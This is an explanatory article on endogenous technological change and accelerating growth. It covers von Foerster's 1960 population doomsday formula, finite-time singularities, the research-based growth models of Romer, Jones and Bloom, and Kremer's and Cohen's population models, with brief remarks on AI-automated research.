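# Endogenous technological change and accelerating growth: population, research and advanced AI

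## Exponential growth, accelerating growth and infinity at a finite date

Endogenous technological change is technological progress that an economic model explains through research, population or investment, instead of taking its rate as given. Such models contain a feedback loop in which a bigger economy can support more people or machines looking for improvements, and those improvements make the economy bigger. Depending on how strong these effects are, a model may produce steady growth, accelerating growth or infinite output at a finite date that can be calculated. Economists built these models to explain how population and output changed over thousands of years. Some researchers now apply them to AI systems that do research.

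The most famous date of this kind was Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, put it in the title of an article in *Science* in November 1960. They had gathered 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent, which is a good fit for data of that age. It rises to infinity as the fitted date approaches. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

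The formula gives 131 billion people for the middle of 2025. The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) puts the actual number at 8.2 billion, a sixteenth of that. The formula still gives about 27 billion even if the date when it reaches infinity is moved to the late end of its margin of error and the other fitted numbers stay the same.

Still, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. The error then grew quickly. The formula has the population passing 8.2 billion in 2004, but the United Nations (2024) estimates that it reached that level in 2024. The UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

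Population stopped following the curve because birth rates fell. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article came out, and the birth rate is now roughly half what it was then, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. The equation does leave this out, but the criticism is a little unfair to the article, whose last page calculates that a constant population would need a birth rate about half the 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. It mentions heavy taxes on larger families as one way to achieve this. The three authors expected such control to be extraordinarily difficult, and they had no mechanism by which birth rates would fall without it.

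The growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s, but the formula's totals stayed roughly right for another quarter of a century. Totals depend largely on past growth, so a break in the pattern appears in the growth rate long before it appears in the total.

### One equation for all three kinds of growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per year divided by its current size. The doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. Under exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, and so is the doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. An economy growing at 2 percent a year therefore doubles about every 35 years, whether it is small or large. Under accelerating growth, the growth rate rises and the doubling time gets shorter.

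Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot derived acceleration from an assumption about crowding. Biologists often suppose that each extra animal makes life harder for the others, so that the growth rate falls as numbers rise and the population levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles behave roughly like this. But people communicate and can form coalitions against a hostile environment, and so, the three argued, larger numbers might raise the human growth rate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the assumption as

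dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the population or economy, dy/dt is its increase per year, and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is s·y^B. So B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. At B = 0 size makes no difference and growth is exponential. At B = 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate. (If B is negative, y keeps rising but its growth rate falls.) The 1960 population curve corresponds to a B of about 1.01; for world output, Roodman prefers an estimate of 0.55.

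For any B other than zero, collecting the y terms on one side and integrating from a starting size y0 gives the solution:

y = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

Suppose B is positive. As time t passes, the bracket shrinks at a steady pace. Because y is the bracket raised to a negative power, y becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

t = y0^(−B) / (s·B)

This date is a finite-time singularity, and growth towards it is hyperbolic.

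Three hypothetical economies illustrate the difference. Each starts at size 1 and initially grows at 2 percent a year, so s = 0.02. They differ only in B.

| | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 34.7 years | 29.3 years | 25.0 years |
| Second doubling | 34.7 years | 20.7 years | 12.5 years |
| Third doubling | 34.7 years | 14.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Fourth doubling | 34.7 years | 10.4 years | 3.1 years |
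| Growth rate at 16 times the starting size | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| Infinite size | never | year 100 | year 50 |

With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and because the sum never exceeds 50, infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years. With B = 0.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and the total is 100 years. Any B above zero produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time, though the end date may be remote. At B = 0.01 it is 5,000 years away, and someone living in the first few centuries would struggle to tell the curve from an exponential.

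The table also shows that the current growth rate can overstate the doubling time when growth is accelerating. All three economies start at 2 percent growth, which by the rule of 70 implies a doubling time of 35 years, but the economy with B = 1 doubles in only 25 years because its growth rate rises along the way. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the same equation to AI software that speeds up its own development, and show how much this difference affects the date of the singularity. With B set at 0.39, the singularity comes after 16.65 months if the current growth rate implies a doubling time of 4.5 months, but after 19 months if the software actually takes 4.5 months to double. They offer both figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

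### Faster growth, accelerating growth, infinite growth

People often conflate three claims that need quite different evidence: that growth is faster than it used to be, that it keeps accelerating, and that it reaches infinity at a finite date.

Two average growth rates are enough to show that growth is faster than before. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with what Roodman calls remarkable steadiness. That is fast by the standards of earlier history, but there has been little sign of further acceleration in those two hundred years. A single step up from one constant rate to another would produce the same pattern.

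Growth can keep accelerating forever while its rate stays below a ceiling. If an economy has a large sector growing at 1 percent and a small one growing at 3 percent, total growth climbs from near 1 percent towards 3 percent as the faster sector takes over, but never reaches it. Robin Hanson's model of economic history, which Roodman reviews, adds up exponentials in this way, with each new mode of growth overtaking the last. With a fixed list of modes, the growth rate has an upper bound, so a singularity would require an unending series of ever faster modes.

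Nor does a growth rate that rises without any ceiling guarantee infinity at a finite date. The standard counterexample is the double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself growing exponentially:

y = 2^(2^(t/25))

An economy's growth rate can keep rising while its size remains finite on every date. For example, an economy could start at size 2 with a growth rate of 1.9 percent that doubles every 25 years. Its size would reach 4 after 25 years, 16 after 50, 256 after 75 and 65,536 after 100, when its growth rate would be above 30 percent. By year 250 its size would be a 309-digit number, which is finite but absurd as an economic quantity.

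The doubling times explain why. The first doubling takes 25 years, exactly as in the hyperbolic case with B = 1, and the next three take 14.6, 10.4 and 8.0 years. Each is shorter than the last, but by a smaller proportion each time. Completing n doublings takes 25·log₂(n+1) years, which grows without limit as n increases, whereas in the hyperbolic case the total never exceeds 50 years. A finite-time singularity occurs exactly when all the remaining doublings together take a finite time, so shortening doubling times are necessary but not sufficient.

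Some growth models produce double exponentials. Roodman cites a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which population and technology drive each other and growth can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. The growth rates in Lee's equations depend on the logarithms of population and technology, whereas the growth rate in von Foerster's depends on a power of population. A logarithm rises far more slowly than any positive power. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on further research. In their model, any such delay, however short, replaces the singularity with double-exponential growth.

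The singularity is hard to establish from a historical record because a few doublings, each faster than the last, are compatible with a hyperbola, a double exponential, or a growth rate that is rising towards a higher constant level. These curves diverge clearly only at sizes that nobody has observed yet.

### What the infinity means

No population or economy becomes infinite, so an equation that gives that result is being applied outside the conditions in which it holds. In the 1960 formula, for example, the doubling time is about half the time remaining before the date when population becomes infinite. Shendruk calculates that world population would therefore have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. A human pregnancy takes nine months, so the formula had to fail before its date even if families had stayed as large as they were in 1960.

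AI researchers who use the equation tend to read it the same way. Li and colleagues start from work on automated AI research by Chan and others, who treat "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their model breaks down, not as a prediction. Roodman, whose model of world output also runs to infinity, suggests reading the result as a sign of where the system could be heading: output may yet rise enormously, or the system may collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

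The curve can still be accurate before its impossible endpoint. In the example with B = 1, suppose the equation holds only until the economy is fifteen times its starting size. The economy reaches that size before year 47, and by then it is growing at 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. Whether growth gets that high depends on when the equation stops holding, which can't be determined from the equation itself. The 1960 formula stopped holding when its predicted growth rate was only about 3 percent.

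### Why ideas can make growth accelerate

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a curve and a loose story about cooperation. Economists get a similar equation from production functions, which are rules for calculating output from inputs. A common one is

Y = A · K^α · N^β · X^ν

Y is output, K is tools and machines, N is people, X is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents α, β and ν measure how strongly output responds to each physical input, and economists usually assume they add up to 1.

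That assumption comes from a thought experiment about copying a village. If a second village has as many people, as many ploughs and as much equally good land as the first, the two together should harvest twice as much as one. Doubling all the physical inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. If land is fixed, only people and tools can double. With a land share ν of 0.2, doubling them raises the harvest by 74 percent, so each person gets 13 percent less. Technology would have to improve by 15 percent to make up the loss.

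An idea is nonrival, meaning any number of people can use it at once without using it up. The second village needs its own ploughs, but it does not need to discover crop rotation again. Copying the village doubles output even with the old ideas, and better ideas raise output further. In the formula above, doubling A as well as the physical inputs quadruples output, so returns to all inputs together, including ideas, are increasing. Roodman credits this explanation of long-run acceleration to Paul Romer and to Michael Kremer, whose model links technology to population.

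To derive von Foerster's equation, let y stand for people, tools and land combined, and assume for now that all of them can expand together. Suppose also that technology rises with y, as y^B. Output is then y times y^B, or y^(1+B). If a fixed share s of output goes into increasing y, then dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). The 1 in the exponent comes from constant returns to physical inputs, and B is the additional contribution of ideas.

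Growth can still reach infinity at a finite date when B is well below 1. At B = 0.5, the economy has to quadruple before technology doubles, so progress in ideas lags behind the resources that support it, but the singularity in the table still arrives in year 100. This is why Roodman sees less conflict than one might expect between evidence that ideas are getting harder to find and a long history of acceleration. The derivation assumes that land does not expand with everything else and that technology is linked to the size of the economy. Both assumptions need defending, and the second has so far only been stipulated.

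Older growth theory leaves out that link. In Robert Solow's model, from the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed percentage rate set outside the model. Saving adds machines, but each further machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so investment alone cannot keep output per person growing. Long-run growth in output per person is steady because the assumed rate of technological progress is steady, and it depends only on that rate. If α is one third and land plays no part, technology that improves by 1.2 percent a year makes output per person grow by 1.8 percent a year indefinitely.

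When a model determines technology and everything else internally, steady growth is a special case. In the equation above, it requires B to be exactly zero. Roodman finds much the same in models with several inputs, where steady positive growth essentially never occurs when no rate is fixed from outside. Such models explain the acceleration of the last ten thousand years fairly easily. The near-constant growth of the richest economies since 1820 is harder to explain this way, and Roodman finds it hard to rule out that those two centuries are a temporary departure from the longer pattern or the beginning of a slowdown.

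## How research produces growth, and when it accelerates by itself

For a bigger economy to grow faster, somebody has to turn its extra resources into better technology. In most models of endogenous technological change, researchers do this. The research equation gives the amount they add to technology each year:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is research effort (for now, the number of researchers), and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how total research output responds to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41 percent more discoveries, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

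The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the next discovery. Earlier inventions such as calculus and computers help later researchers, which raises φ. But people tend to make the easy discoveries first, and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, both of which lower φ. If φ is zero, these effects cancel out, and each researcher adds the same amount to technology every year, however advanced it already is.

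Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

More research effort raises the growth rate. If φ is below 1, more advanced technology lowers the growth rate, and 1 − φ measures how strongly. Economists call this diminishing returns to ideas, and many write β for 1 − φ.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth can slow even if φ is positive. Suppose φ is 0.5 and technology becomes a hundred times as advanced. Each researcher now adds ten times as much per year. But a 1 percent improvement is now a hundred times as large, so if λ is 1, it takes ten times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

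### A fixed number of researchers

If research effort is constant, the research equation has the same form as von Foerster's population equation, with φ in place of 1 + B. Starting from a growth rate g0, the growth rate after t years is

g = g0 / (1 + (1−φ)·g0·t)

If φ is above 1, the denominator shrinks to zero and technology reaches a finite-time singularity after 1/((φ−1)·g0) years. If φ equals 1, the growth rate stays constant. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero, but technology still improves without limit. The table assumes that technology initially grows at 2 percent a year.

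| φ | Growth rate after 50 years | Growth rate after 100 years | Technology after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1% | 4 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.7% | 3 |
| −2 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.9 |

So a fixed number of researchers can produce accelerating growth only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that φ exceeds 1.

### A growing number of researchers

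Now let research effort grow at a constant rate n. The growth rate of technology then changes, in percentage terms, by

λn − (1−φ)·g

per year. If φ is 1, the second term disappears and g itself rises exponentially. Take n = 1 percent and λ = 1. The growth rate of technology doubles about every 70 years, so it goes from 2 percent to 4 percent in 70 years and reaches 30 percent after about 270. This is the double exponential again, with no singularity.

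If φ is below 1, the second term acts as a brake that gets stronger as growth speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles where the two terms are equal:

g = λn / (1−φ)

With n at 1 percent and λ at 1, technology ends up growing at 2 percent a year if φ is 0.5, at 1 percent if φ is 0, and at a third of a percent if φ is −2. An economy that starts below its long-run rate will accelerate for a while on the way up to it, but no further. If the number of researchers stops growing, the long-run rate is zero. (If φ is above 1, more researchers just bring the singularity forward.)

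These are growth rates of technology. Output per person can grow one and a half times as fast, as it does in the Solow example, but the pattern is the same.

### Romer's model and Jones's objection

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gave the best-known version with φ equal to 1. He first asked why private firms would do research at all. In Solow's model everyone can use new technology for free, so no firm has a reason to pay for it. Romer pointed out that a design can be nonrival and still be partly excludable, meaning its owner can stop others from using it, for example by encrypting a program or using the law against copying.

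Romer's example was a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. If it sold each drive for only what an additional one costs to make, its revenue would cover the factory and its workers' wages but not the engineers. Such research therefore requires firms that can charge more than that, so he dropped the usual assumption that firms accept a market price.

When φ is 1, the growth rate is proportional to research effort. Romer measured that effort by human capital, meaning education and training, rather than headcount. In his model, a large population therefore does not guarantee fast growth, and an economy with too little human capital may not grow at all. A larger market speeds up growth because it makes research more profitable. A subsidy that permanently increased research would permanently raise the growth rate.

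Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that this did not fit the record of industrialised countries, where research had expanded enormously but growth had not sped up. The share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993 (Jones 2002), and the workforce was growing too. Alwyn Young (1998), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, described the same pattern across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where research increased while growth was stagnant or declining.

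Jones kept most of Romer's model but let φ be less than 1. Research still produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth and other things usually taken as given. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

The two models give different results if a country permanently doubles its number of researchers. With φ and λ both equal to 1, the growth rate doubles permanently. With φ at 0 and research effort otherwise growing at 1 percent a year, the growth rate jumps from 1 to 2 percent, then gradually falls back to 1 percent. A formula in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) implies that half of the increase is gone after about 40 years. Technology ends up twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but it grows no faster.

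### Is φ = 1 a reasonable assumption?

With a fixed number of researchers, growth is steady only if φ is exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge assumption. Jones makes the same criticism of models that rely on ever better-educated researchers instead of more researchers. Those models require a child whose parents have twice as much human capital to learn twice as much per hour of school, and he sees essentially no evidence of that.

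But φ = 1 may still be a good approximation for a time. If φ is 0.99 and research effort is constant, growth that starts at 2 percent takes 5,000 years to halve. Even at 0.9, growth falls only from 2 percent to 1.7 percent over a century, which would be hard to detect in economic statistics. So for using Romer's model over the next few decades, whether φ is near 1 matters far more than whether it is exactly 1.

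Jones's model also has a knife-edge, since it requires the population to grow exponentially. He defends this assumption in two ways. First, population growth is a historical fact, so a model can take it as given. Second, living things, from bacteria to people, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas nothing comparable makes discoveries arise in proportion to earlier discoveries. The second argument explains why exponential growth is the natural starting point for a population, but it doesn't show that people will go on having enough children to sustain it.

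### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Given the national figures that Jones used in 1995, φ could still be exactly 1 for each product if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. Suppose a country has 100 researchers improving ten products. Its population doubles, and now 200 researchers are improving twenty products. Each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before, so doubling the total number of researchers has not raised growth. Several economists, including Young, built models along these lines in the 1990s.

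Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. It should be constant if φ and λ are both 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, they tested this for individual products, firms and the whole economy.

They estimated research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. In an earlier draft of the same article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain why they did not simply adjust the spending for inflation. Wages rise as technology improves, so a fixed team of researchers costs more each year. With that adjustment alone, research would appear to become less productive even in Romer's model. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less talented researchers, if they earn less.

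Computer chips are their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. By 2014, the industry needed 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep up that pace. If research productivity had stayed constant, chip density would have been doubling about every six weeks. Research productivity fell on every measure, but the factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. It is 8 if each company's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 347 if only Intel is counted, which was a tiny company in 1971.

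For crops, the researchers compared growth in yields per acre with spending on breeding and crop protection. For medicine, they looked at new drugs and at the decline in deaths from cancer and heart disease, with clinical trials or publications as the measure of research. The table below gives the 2017 results, except that the value of 1 − φ for the whole economy is the published one. Ranges come from using two measures of research.

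| | Yearly fall in research productivity | 1 − φ, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | about 5% | 3.1 |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 |
| Soybeans | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 |
| Wheat | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 |
| Cotton | from a 3.4% fall to a 1.3% rise | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 3.5% | – |
| Cancer deaths | 0.6–5.7% | – |
| Heart disease deaths | 3.7–7.2% | – |

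Exceptions include cotton research, where one measure shows rising productivity, and cancer research, which became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before the trend reversed. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell at more than 85 percent of companies listed on the American stock market, by around 10 percent a year on average. This evidence is broader than the case studies but less precise, because they measured a company's ideas by growth in its sales, market value or workforce, which can change for many other reasons.

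For the whole US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares investment in research, software and other intellectual products with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that rate of decline, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. The case studies could miss progress that comes from entirely new products, but the national figures should include it.

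Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but diminishing returns are far weaker for chips. When λ is 1, the strength of diminishing returns, 1 − φ, equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, that is about 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5 percent divided by about 1.5 percent, or above 3. Chip research became less productive quickly because chips improved so quickly. Even with 1 − φ at 0.2, the growth formula implies that the rate of progress in chips would have halved by 1985 if companies had frozen their research effort in 1971.

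The figure of 3.1 means that φ is about −2, far below 1. If research effort stopped growing, technology growth of 2 percent a year would fall to 1 percent in about 16 years. If research effort grew at 1 percent a year, technology would eventually grow at about 0.3 percent a year. Technology has grown faster than that because research effort grew by more than 4 percent a year, far faster than the population. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better allocation of workers and a rising share of people doing research, both in America and in the countries whose ideas it uses. None of these can continue forever; the share of people in research, for example, can't exceed 100 percent.

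Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, but there is no consensus on its value. If λ were 0.75, their estimate of 1 − φ would fall to roughly 2.3. The long-run growth rate, however, depends on the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, which would hardly change. Historical data allow a much more precise estimate of this ratio than of either λ or 1 − φ separately.

### Challenges to the measurement

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note on an early version of the study, objected to the word "harder". It pointed out that 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so it is not surprising that it takes more researchers than the first one did. A later note, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, questioned the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark.

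This is a fair point for chips. Each researcher in 2014 added more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip per year as a researcher in 1971. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But for the economy as a whole, a φ of −2 means that even fixed additions to productivity have become harder to achieve.

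The choice of units affects the meaning of "harder" more than it affects acceleration. Measuring technology by A² instead of A would double its growth rate and halve 1 − φ, but 1 − φ would still be positive, so a fixed number of researchers would still produce a falling growth rate.

A more serious problem is that the cause of the decline is uncertain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* shows research effort rising while growth stays flat, and the usual explanation is that discoveries use up the easier opportunities. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on a forum about progress, compares this to a driver who presses the accelerator harder without gaining speed. The cause could be inherent diminishing returns, but it could also be a fault in the car. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention one possible fault in how research is done, which is that established companies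 may be spending more on research that protects their market position and adds little to technology.

If wasteful research explains much of the decline, the true φ is higher than the estimate, and better institutions could recover some of the lost growth. The national data can't easily separate the two explanations, because technology and research spending have both risen for decades. There is some evidence that discovery itself has become harder. The economist Ben Jones, whose work Bloom and colleagues cite, found that inventors are getting older at their first patent and that research teams are getting larger, as one would expect if people have more to learn before reaching the frontier.

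Errors in the data could also exaggerate the decline. If early statistics missed a lot of research, effort has grown by less than it seems. For chips, the researchers tried to avoid this by including companies that have since disappeared or faded. Help from other fields, such as a materials scientist's discovery that improves chips, cannot explain the decline, because it would make chip research look more productive. The result also doesn't seem to depend on the choice of study. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* considers these results alongside evidence from other papers and reaches a broadly similar view.

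The estimate of 3.1 is therefore uncertain, but φ would have to be far higher than estimated to reach 1. A fixed number of researchers could make growth accelerate only if φ were above 1.

### When research effort responds to technology

Growth can accelerate even when φ is below 1 if better technology leads to more research. Suppose that each 1 percent improvement in technology raises research effort by a percent, so that L is proportional to A^a. The research equation becomes

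dA/dt = constant · A^(φ+λa)

and the total exponent now decides the outcome. Technology reaches a finite-time singularity if φ + λa is above 1, which is the same as λa being greater than 1 − φ. With λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 3.1, research effort would have to rise by more than 3.1 percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology.

Larger research budgets do not achieve this if the money goes to human researchers. An economy that becomes 1 percent richer can spend 1 percent more on research, but its researchers' wages also rise by about 1 percent, so it can hire no more of them than before. But in what economists call lab equipment models, research uses goods instead of people, and its input is a share of the economy's output. Output rises in proportion to technology, so a is 1. If λ is also 1, even a φ of zero is enough for steady exponential growth with a constant population.

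*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition of this kind for an economy with many fields of research. Growth accelerates if spillovers between fields, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. As long as only people can do research, higher output can increase research only by increasing the population or the share of people working on new ideas.

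## Population limited by technology: when it produces acceleration and when it does not

For most of history, higher output led to more people and barely raised their income. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two older ideas to show how this could make growth accelerate. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the food supply limits population. Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population produces more inventions because it contains more potential inventors. If both are right, better technology supports more people, who then improve technology faster.

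### Kremer's simple model

Kremer starts with an economy that needs only people and land:

Y = A · N^(1−ν) · X^ν

This is the earlier production function without tools, so N is population, X is land and ν is the land share. Since the amount of land never changes, X can be set to 1. Dividing by the population then gives income per person:

y = A / N^ν

Better technology raises income per person. A larger population lowers it, because each person has less land to work with.

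The next assumption comes from Malthus. At some level of income, ȳ, births just balance deaths. Population grows when income is above this level and shrinks when it is below. The level need not be bare survival, and it can differ between countries if people in some of them have stronger reasons to have children. Kremer first assumes that population adjusts instantly, so that income is always at ȳ. Population is then

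N = (A / ȳ)^(1/ν)

which is the most people that the technology can support at that income. If the land share is one third, the exponent is 3, so a 1 percent improvement in technology raises the population by about 3 percent.

Finally, Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Ten times as many people therefore produce ten times as many inventions. Each invention improves technology by a given percentage, so the growth rate of technology is

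g = δ · N

This is the research equation with λ and φ both equal to 1, and with the whole population counted as research effort. Population grows 1/ν times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is

n = (δ/ν) · N

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with B equal to 1. Population becomes infinite after 1/n0 years, where n0 is the initial growth rate.

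In Kremer's model, if a population of 100 million initially grows at 0.1 percent a year, it first doubles after 500 years and reaches a singularity in year 1,000. This happens because population growth speeds up as technological growth does. If the number of researchers instead grew at a constant rate, the same research equation would make technology grow as a double exponential, which stays finite at every date.

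N counts everyone who shares the same technology, which is usually far more than one country's population. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use other countries' inventions, not because it has invented a lot. So the model does not imply that the most populous countries should be the richest or grow fastest.

### How a limit on population speeds up growth

Malthus's limit holds population down at any given moment, but in Kremer's model it also drives the acceleration. Suppose that the land share is one third and a better plough raises output by 10 percent. At first, everyone is 10 percent richer. Then more children survive, the land becomes more crowded, and income falls back to its old level once the population has grown by 33 percent. There are now a third more potential inventors, so technology improves a third faster.

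If people had kept the extra income instead of having more children, the number of inventors would have stayed the same, technology would have kept improving at the old rate, and growth would have been exponential. The acceleration therefore depends on people staying poor. If births and deaths balanced at twice the income, the same technology would support only an eighth as many people, and so an eighth as many inventors.

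Population growth could reduce total invention if crowding made people too poor to invent much. Kremer considers this possibility because research productivity was low in some poor, populous countries, such as India and China. With a land share of one third, 1 percent more people means about a third of a percent less income each. Total invention would fall only if this made each person more than 1 percent less inventive, which requires inventiveness to rise faster than the cube of income. If the economy also uses tools and machines, and land's share is only 0.1, inventiveness would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income. The problem arises only when something other than better technology, such as a policy of encouraging births, causes population to grow. When better technology causes the growth, income returns to ȳ and each person is as inventive as before.

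If technology stops improving, the acceleration disappears. Population fills whatever room is left and levels off, as in the logistic equation that biologists use for animals with a fixed food supply:

dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that can be supported, and r is the growth rate when the population is far below K. With r at 1 percent and K at 100 million, the population grows at 0.9 percent a year at 10 million, 0.5 percent at 50 million and 0.1 percent at 90 million.

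One more equation turns this slowdown into a hyperbola. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, reviews models in which people raise the carrying capacity, at a percentage rate proportional to their number:

dK/dt = γ · K · N

If population quickly catches up with each increase in carrying capacity, N stays close to K, and the two equations reduce to dN/dt = γ·N², which is again hyperbolic growth. This lasts only while population can grow much faster than the carrying capacity rises. After that, population grows exponentially at the rate r.

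Acceleration here requires feedback from population to technology. If technology improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, carrying capacity and population would still grow together forever, but only exponentially.

### How much each extra person adds to the limit

Joel Cohen, the mathematical biologist who criticised von Foerster's formula, proposed a model in 1995 that leaves out technology altogether:

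dN/dt = r · N · (K − N)

dK/dt = c · dN/dt

Each additional person takes up one place and creates c new ones. Cohen named c after the Marquis de Condorcet, who was optimistic that human ingenuity would solve the problems of a growing population. DASIL, a teaching site at Grinnell College, gives the example of doctors who cure diseases better when more of them work together, which would raise c.

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, describe three possible outcomes, depending on c. If c is above 1, the number of free places grows with the population, and growth is hyperbolic. If c is exactly 1, the number of free places stays the same and growth is exponential. If c is below 1, the free places run out and population levels off.

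The hyperbolic case requires the growth rate to depend on the number of free places, as it does in Cohen's first equation. In the ordinary logistic equation, the growth rate depends on the proportion of places that are free, which cannot exceed 100 percent. With c = 2 in that version, the growth rate would settle at half of r, and there would be no singularity.

Cohen expected each additional person to contribute less as the population grew, so he set c equal to L/N, where L is a constant. Growth then accelerates until the population reaches L and slows down afterwards. For example, suppose the population starts at 1 million, the carrying capacity starts at 1.1 million, and L is 10 million. When the population reaches 10 million, its growth rate is about 140 times the initial rate, but the population eventually stops growing at about 37 million. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial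 Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, points out that carrying capacity can never fall in this model. He adds a negative effect of consumption that grows faster than population, so that beyond a certain population size, an extra person lowers the carrying capacity.

In Cohen's model, carrying capacity changes only when population does, so diminishing returns can stop growth completely. In Kremer's model, even a constant population would keep inventing and raising its own limit, so diminishing returns may only slow growth.

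### The condition for acceleration

In his more general model, Kremer uses Jones's research equation, with any values of λ and φ:

g = δ · N^λ / A^(1−φ)

Because income stays at ȳ, technology must always equal ȳ·N^ν. Substituting this for A, and remembering that population grows 1/ν times as fast as technology, gives

n = constant · N^(λ − ν(1−φ))

The exponent on N is the B of von Foerster's equation. Population growth accelerates, and reaches a finite-time singularity, if the exponent is positive:

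λ > ν(1 − φ)

A smaller land share lets the economy gain more inventors for the same increase in the difficulty of research. Suppose the population doubles. With λ at 1, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. But supporting them at the same income takes better technology, and if φ is below 1, better technology makes the next percentage improvement harder. Technology has to be 26 percent better if the land share is one third, but only 7 percent better if it is 0.1.

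This condition is a special case of the condition for acceleration when research effort responds to technology, λa > 1 − φ, where a is the percentage increase in research effort for each 1 percent improvement in technology. In a Malthusian economy, a is 1/ν, where ν is the land share. If λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, growth accelerates only if research effort rises by more than 3.1 percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology. A land share of one third gives an increase of 3 percent, which is slightly too little, while a land share of 0.1 gives 10 percent, which is more than enough.

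The table shows what this means for a population that starts out growing at 0.1 percent a year, with λ at 1.

| Land share ν | 1 − φ | Exponent on population | Growth rate at 16 times the starting population | Infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 1 | 1.6% | year 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63% | year 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2% | about year 1,100 |
| 1/3 | 3.1 | −0.03 | 0.09% | never |
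| 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.69 | 0.68% | about year 1,450 |

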